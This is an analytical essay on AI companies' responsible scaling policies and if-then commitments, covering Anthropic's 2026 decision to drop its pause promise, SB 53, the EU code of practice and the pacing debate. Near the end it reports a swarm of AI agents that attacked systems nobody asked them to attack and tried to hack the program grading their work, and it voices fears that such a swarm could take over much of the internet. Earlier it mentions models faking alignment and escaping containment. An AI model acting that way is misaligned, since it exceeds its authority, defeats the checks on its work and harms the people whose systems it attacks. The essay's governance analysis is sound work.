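*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short post from 2025, criticised the choice of thresholds by asking what conditions people would have written down in 2020. It suggested three: a model behaves deceptively or pretends to be aligned, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or shows some ability to act as an agent. By 2025, models had met or nearly met all three. The post concluded that companies should honour the commitments they would have made, and pause at least until safety researchers agreed on the right protections and the companies had put them in place. It argued that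 whether a model had strictly met each condition did not matter much, because companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

The proposal is weak because its author chose the conditions after the fact, knowing that models had met them. The conditions are also poor tripwires by Karnofsky's criteria, since "some degree" of agency implies no particular catastrophe. Still, the post identifies a real problem with thresholds that companies write as they go. Each new capability looks less alarming once it has arrived without disaster, and a company can always set the next threshold a little higher. Karnofsky expected many early tests and protections to look ill-conceived within a year or two. If a company revised its thresholds for that reason, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it had learned something or had merely got used to the danger.

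### What the companies promised

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It committed to release a model only if its rating, after protections, was medium or lower, and to stop developing it if that rating was critical.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 was weaker. If a model approached a critical capability before the protections were ready, the company would pause release or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The company could therefore respond to a warning by testing again, as long as it kept models from reaching critical capabilities without adequate security. It also had not yet decided which protections each capability required.

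In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, signed a set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This wording is as firm as anything in the companies' own policies and makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue. But each company would define its own thresholds and judge whether it had exceeded them, and nobody could penalise a signatory that broke its commitments.

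By the time Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic acted on its own commitment in May 2025 by activating its ASL-3 protections. It had said that its safety and security teams were hiring much faster to have the ASL-3 measures ready in time. Karnofsky had predicted in his paper that commitments would help companies with this kind of planning.

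Prominent scientists also took up the idea. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on companies to make detailed "if-then" commitments, open to independent scrutiny, until regulation was complete. *Science* published the paper in May 2024, four months before Karnofsky's paper. Bengio and colleagues asked governments for more than most RSPs contained. Rules would tighten automatically when AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. Developers would have to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, and governments would have to be ready to halt development in response to worrying capabilities. David Krueger, a co-author, had disputed Hubinger's faith in capability evaluations, and he and his colleagues likewise warned that existing tests could reveal dangerous capabilities but not reliably rule them out.

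Little of this can be credited to Karnofsky's October 2023 essay. Anthropic had adopted its policy five weeks before he posted it, and the British government was already promoting "responsible capability scaling" for its summit. More can plausibly be credited to the wider campaign for such commitments. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had worked with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch" the idea, and in the Carnegie paper that he had mostly promoted it in private, by encouraging companies to adopt such commitments. Similar policies followed, but his accounts do not show which companies he persuaded or what they would have done without him.

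### California and the European Union

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as a set of disclosure, reporting and transparency duties. The act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, what protections it applies when a model crosses them, and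 how it reviews those protections before release or extensive internal use.

The company must then comply with its own framework. If it has promised to stop training at a certain threshold and continues past it, California's attorney general can sue. But the law does not require such a promise, and a company can remove one if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company in this group.

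The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those on safety and security. Companies can comply in other ways, and the chairs who led the drafting called the code a "voluntary tool" in a statement on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. A company that signs it must divide each serious risk into tiers, justify which tiers it considers acceptable, and describe the protections each tier would require. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier. Before selling a model, it must assess the risks and, if they are unacceptable, add protections and repeat the assessment. The code also requires the structured search for unfamiliar risks that Campos had found missing from RSPs.

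| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Required, and the company must publish it | Required, and regulators must receive an unredacted copy |
| Particular protections | None prescribed for a given capability; the company chooses | The company chooses, but its framework must be at least "state-of-the-art" |
| Halt | Only if the company's own framework promises one | A model must not go on sale while its risks are unacceptable by the company's criteria |

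The code comes closer to a conditional pause, because a company's framework must address unacceptable risk. The company's judgement of what is acceptable also affects whether it proceeds with development, as well as release. Regulators have some power to act on their own. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order the recall of a model, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). However, neither text names a capability at which every developer must stop.

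SB 53 and the EU code both show some influence from the companies' policies. In SB 53, the California legislature noted that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, and it required publication because their reporting was inconsistent. GovAI also described the companies' frameworks as a foundation for regulation. Bengio helped write both the *Science* paper and the EU code.

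In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky said it was too early for governments to prescribe specific if-then commitments and suggested encouraging companies to write their own. SB 53 does roughly that. But he had expected the companies' policies to be only a minimum, whereas California requires a company to provide only the protections it has chosen. A California Legislature analysis called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom had vetoed.

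### The dispute over the record

Habryka and Karnofsky argued about these results in 2026, in the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Habryka wrote that if-then commitments were dead. He thought that no company or country had really signed on to them, and that the few companies that tried something similar had come to regret it. He also thought that nobody had worked out how to make a law depend on the result of a capability test. In his view, the only threshold that had ever had much chance of becoming policy was the amount of computing power used in training, which advocates of RSPs had considered too crude.

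Habryka saw more movement towards rules that affect companies immediately. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for certain harms, and Senator Bernie Sanders and other members of Congress had called for a moratorium on new data centres. He also counted the EU's AI Act among these rules, because it imposes duties on all developers of frontier models as soon as it takes effect, regardless of their test results.

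Karnofsky agreed that there was far less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped, and that some of the original hopes for RSPs now looked untenable. But he thought that SB 53 and the EU code both had significant elements of the if-then approach, whereas the campaign for an immediate pause had made no progress. He also thought that the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities and adding protections to match had considerably affected how companies behave. Another early defender of RSPs was more pessimistic, and wrote in the same thread that it had become "extremely unlikely" that RSPs would be turned into regulation.

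Habryka overstated his case about the companies. OpenAI's framework and the Seoul commitments both contained explicit promises to stop, though he could fairly object that a company free to rewrite a promise has not committed to much. His claim about the law is stronger. SB 53 covers companies based on an amount of computing power, then lets them choose both the "if" and the "then". The EU code has more of the structure Karnofsky described, but it also lets companies propose the thresholds.

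Karnofsky's comparison with an immediate pause also makes his side look better than it should. Habryka replied that he had never thought a sudden pause in 2023 was feasible, and that the real alternative was to put the same effort into liability, data-centre limits and other measures that would slow AI directly. Karnofsky thought it was unfair to compare one specific proposal with such a broad collection. When he instead compared efforts to slow AI directly with efforts to test models and add protections, he still saw more progress on testing and protections. SB 1047 never became law and the data-centre moratoriums were only proposals, so Habryka's best example of a direct rule in force was the AI Act, the same law that the EU code helps companies obey.

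## Anthropic drops its pause commitment, 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had called the policy a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Karnofsky, who was married to Anthropic's president, led the rewrite. He had started advising the company on the policy about a year after its adoption, joined full time in January 2025, and began pushing for the change a month later.

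### From promises to goals

Anthropic had been loosening the policy for some time. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes a log of the changes. In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold safety margin and doubled the interval between tests to six months. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below, the IOU Greenblatt had complained about. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It had also widened its escape clause. GovAI noted that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, whereas it had previously needed an "extreme emergency".

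Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks all developers would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go further, with developers making a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not misuse or steal such a model. That would probably require security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict protections and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. Now, as GovAI pointed out, it starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

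Anthropic meant two new kinds of document to make up for the dropped commitment. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and the company grades its own progress towards them. By 2 April it had met two: it had launched research projects on unconventional security measures and finished an internal report on how different data retention could improve its safeguards. Meeting these goals shows that the company is working on security, but not that its models are secure. Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months, are more informative. They cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, estimate the overall risk, and explain why the company went ahead. But Anthropic has to get them reviewed externally only once its models are extremely capable, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks.

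Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Under its definition, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its contribution to AI research appears to have doubled the pace of progress.

- **A clear lead:** Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
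- **Careful competitors:** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are as good.

These are still conditional pauses, but they now depend on competitors as well as on Anthropic's own models. Neither condition would be met in a close race between secretive companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met. Karnofsky thought these provisions mainly signalled intentions, and that both their benefits and their drawbacks were "pretty low". In April the company added a reminder that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

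### The grey zone

Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 greatly influenced Karnofsky's view of thresholds. The company activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but this did not show that an amateur could build a weapon with a model's help, so Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

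He called this gap the "grey zone". METR's escape clause had assumed that a developer would eventually be able to tell governments that its models posed an immediate catastrophic danger. Karnofsky now thought it had been a mistake to expect a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. A company that stops on entering the grey zone can show others only that it is uncertain about the danger.

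The same problem was appearing in AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

One LessWrong commenter answered that Anthropic could hardly expect a consensus when it had made no public sacrifice to create one, and that it should have warned the public when the thresholds began to trigger. The grey zone explains why a pause might fail to persuade others, but it does not show that a company should continue. Uncertainty could equally be a reason to stop until the developer can show that the risk is low, the default Aguirre wanted in 2023. Anthropic now recommends that the industry make that kind of argument, but it will not bind itself to the same standard.

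### Karnofsky's reasons

In his post on the revision, Karnofsky listed three goals he had for RSPs in 2023: to make companies work urgently on protections, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He wrote that a voluntary pause "was never a major part of the hope".

He judged the first goal a partial success. Anthropic had become much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give forbidden answers, and he did not think it would have managed this without the policy. Filters that block dangerous requests have to work inside products that many teams run, and they annoy customers when they block harmless requests, but a public goal backed by the leadership got busy people to cooperate. He was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort. He was more critical of the security work. The policy had directed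 attention to a few impressive measures against the theft of model weights, perhaps instead of duller improvements that would have helped against many threats. Staff had not agreed on whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop a technically skilled colleague with authorised access.

The next level was the main problem because people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached certain thresholds. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anthropic noted the think tank RAND's conclusion that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Staff preparing for ASL-4 could either gamble on desperate projects or make small improvements and hope that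 the thresholds were far off. Karnofsky preferred ambitious but achievable goals, and he wrote that a runner in a five-kilometre race does better by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

Karnofsky also worried about how the promise affected Anthropic's judgement. Declaring a model to be over a threshold could force the company to stop, so there was enormous pressure to find that it was not. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself. Critics had predicted in 2023 that companies would be tempted to game their own tests, and Karnofsky was now describing that temptation from inside one. His remedy was to remove the requirement to stop, but the pressure he described is at least as good an argument for having outsiders judge the results. He supported outside review but thought it too untested to require yet. Reviewers would see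 highly sensitive information, and it was hard to find qualified ones without ties to Anthropic's staff.

Karnofsky also denied that the race to build powerful AI was a coordination problem, a view he had discussed in a 2025 podcast interview. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of such problems, each side would prefer everyone stopping to everyone racing, but is afraid to stop first. Karnofsky thought that some companies close behind the leaders did not want everyone to stop, and would see a competitor's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He wrote that a unilateral pause in the politics of 2026 would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He added that the leader of a race is in the best position to propose a draw. He could still imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and had written a private document about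 them, but he had very little confidence that he could turn them into a sound rule.

This last argument is a forecast about his competitors, and he did not say which companies he meant. If he was right, a promise to pause alone would have set Anthropic back a great deal and might have done little for safety. But he could have made the same argument in 2023, when he already feared that careless developers would race ahead if careful ones stopped.

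### Karnofsky in 2023 and in 2026

| 2023 | 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies are not enough, and regulation is necessary | The same: "We can't leave this up to the companies" | Kept |
| Early policies are drafts | The same, and a reason to rewrite them completely | Kept |
| A company should say in advance what would make it stop | It should say what would make the whole industry safe, without binding itself to stop alone | Abandoned |
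| The world should pause now | A global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a later one | Reversed |
| Agreement on conditional pauses would make strict regulation easier to get | Political will has fallen well short of what he hoped | Did not come |
| Tests would show the danger in time | Tests may leave the question open for a long time | Did not come |

Karnofsky's denial that he was aiming for a voluntary pause mostly holds up. When critics quoted his 2023 essay, he pointed out that it described consensus leading to regulation, which would have been a strange emphasis if he had expected companies to stop on their own. Habryka, who harshly criticized other people at Anthropic, agreed that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent with him. But a reader of the Carnegie paper, with its promise to delay "if needed", could fairly have expected a stronger commitment to pausing. Karnofsky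 regretted that the original policy had so strongly implied a unilateral commitment.

Karnofsky also changed his mind about the pause itself. In an exchange with Habryka, he wrote that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at about the point where the original RSP implied that Anthropic should stop. He thought the earlier pause would have prevented a great deal of alignment research and other learning while barely reducing catastrophic risk. In 2023 he had argued instead that existing models were already good enough to learn a huge amount from, and that nobody could rule out that slightly larger ones would be dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agreed with Karnofsky's later view, writing that trying to fix the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

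Habryka answered that he would have supported a short pause because it would have made later pauses much more likely, and that he had never valued one for its own sake. If he could choose when to halt, he would probably do so at the level of capabilities he expected in early 2027. Since nobody was close to arranging a global pause by then, he thought the right policy was to stop as soon as possible.

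Karnofsky is probably right that researchers learned more from the models of 2024 and 2025 than they could have from GPT-4. The larger models caused no catastrophe, but this is weaker evidence about the risk, because he had only said that the risk was hard to rule out. His comparison also depends on the later pause being possible. He made it just after helping to remove the only commitment that might have made Anthropic pause, and he did not expect governments to replace it. If the choice was between a pause in 2023 and no pause, his argument doesn't show which was better.

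### The broken promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old policy in practice. But he still thought the company had broken promises that people relied on and made its future promises harder to trust. The old escape clause required a competitor to reach a threshold first, whereas Anthropic was now willing to be the first to reach one. He wanted the company to stop using the word "commitment" for things it only intended to do.

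Habryka thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and Anthropic was right to drop it, but should still answer for having made the promise. He reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they could not secure their systems against state-backed hackers. He also recalled Hubinger's 2023 retort that anyone who found the conditions for a pause unclear could not have read the policy. Hubinger replied that he had only said the policy stated clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. He agreed that people should now have less faith in the original strategy, because it had depended on governments turning the policies into law.

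Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to notice how often such cynicism turned out to be right. A LessWrong commenter searched for a published prediction by Yudkowsky that the policy was empty and found none, though Habryka remembered him making such predictions in front of more than thirty people in 2024.

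The evidence that people relied on the promise is mostly testimony. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. However, Mowshowitz also quoted Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the new version. Thomas admitted that he, the company and many of its staff had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and that this had played some part in recruitment. His admission supports Habryka's account. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so revising it did not break its terms, but the company had let people believe the promise was stronger and had benefited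 from that.

GovAI began with a rather negative view of the revision and ended with a more favourable one. Its researchers thought Anthropic had three options: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep it but use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred the last because the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little to the risk, even when it was adding a lot. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Still, they thought that dropping the promise made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They argued that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that a company which blames a lack of collective action should campaign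 harder for regulation.

GovAI's preference for honesty is reasonable, but a promise that a company will probably break can still have some value, because breaking it is embarrassing and attracts attention. Chris Painter of METR worried about losing that attention. He warned that without a tripwire, danger might increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

### Slowing down without a tripwire

Even so, in July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter asked for the means to slow development later, and had no immediate effect on its pace. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed.

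In September Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, so that companies would have enough time to make them safe and outside evaluators enough time to check. "Pacing does not mean halting model training", he wrote. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

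Faster AI research resembles one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy, but Amodei did not say that a model had crossed it. His other reason was an accident at a different company. So he called for a slowdown in response to events rather than to a condition set in advance. Anthropic immediately committed to one part of his plan, giving outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. The rest required other companies and governments to act. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call the same day, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against the idea two days earlier. This support gives some reason to doubt Karnofsky's belief that some competitors would take advantage of a slowdown, although agreeing in public is much easier than stopping.

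Anthropic did then delay its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, revealed in November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called this a pause. It does resemble the conditional pause of 2023, because Anthropic required a standard of protection, had not reached it, and waited. But by Amodei's account the company had only "recently decided" on that standard, and no incident had prompted it. Outsiders could not have predicted the delay from a published threshold, or complained if it had never happened.

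How much time it gained is unclear. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that starts one large training run six weeks late can lose much less than six weeks of progress if its other research continues.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own AI research, and Amodei proposed that all companies wait 60 to 90 days. This rule is set in advance, but it applies to every finished model, whatever the tests show. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays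 are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two.

He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believed that it could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but did not say what evidence would change that belief. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but thought it did not go far enough. He thought that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore need an international agreement. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, then negotiate, and resume research slowly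 only if the talks failed.
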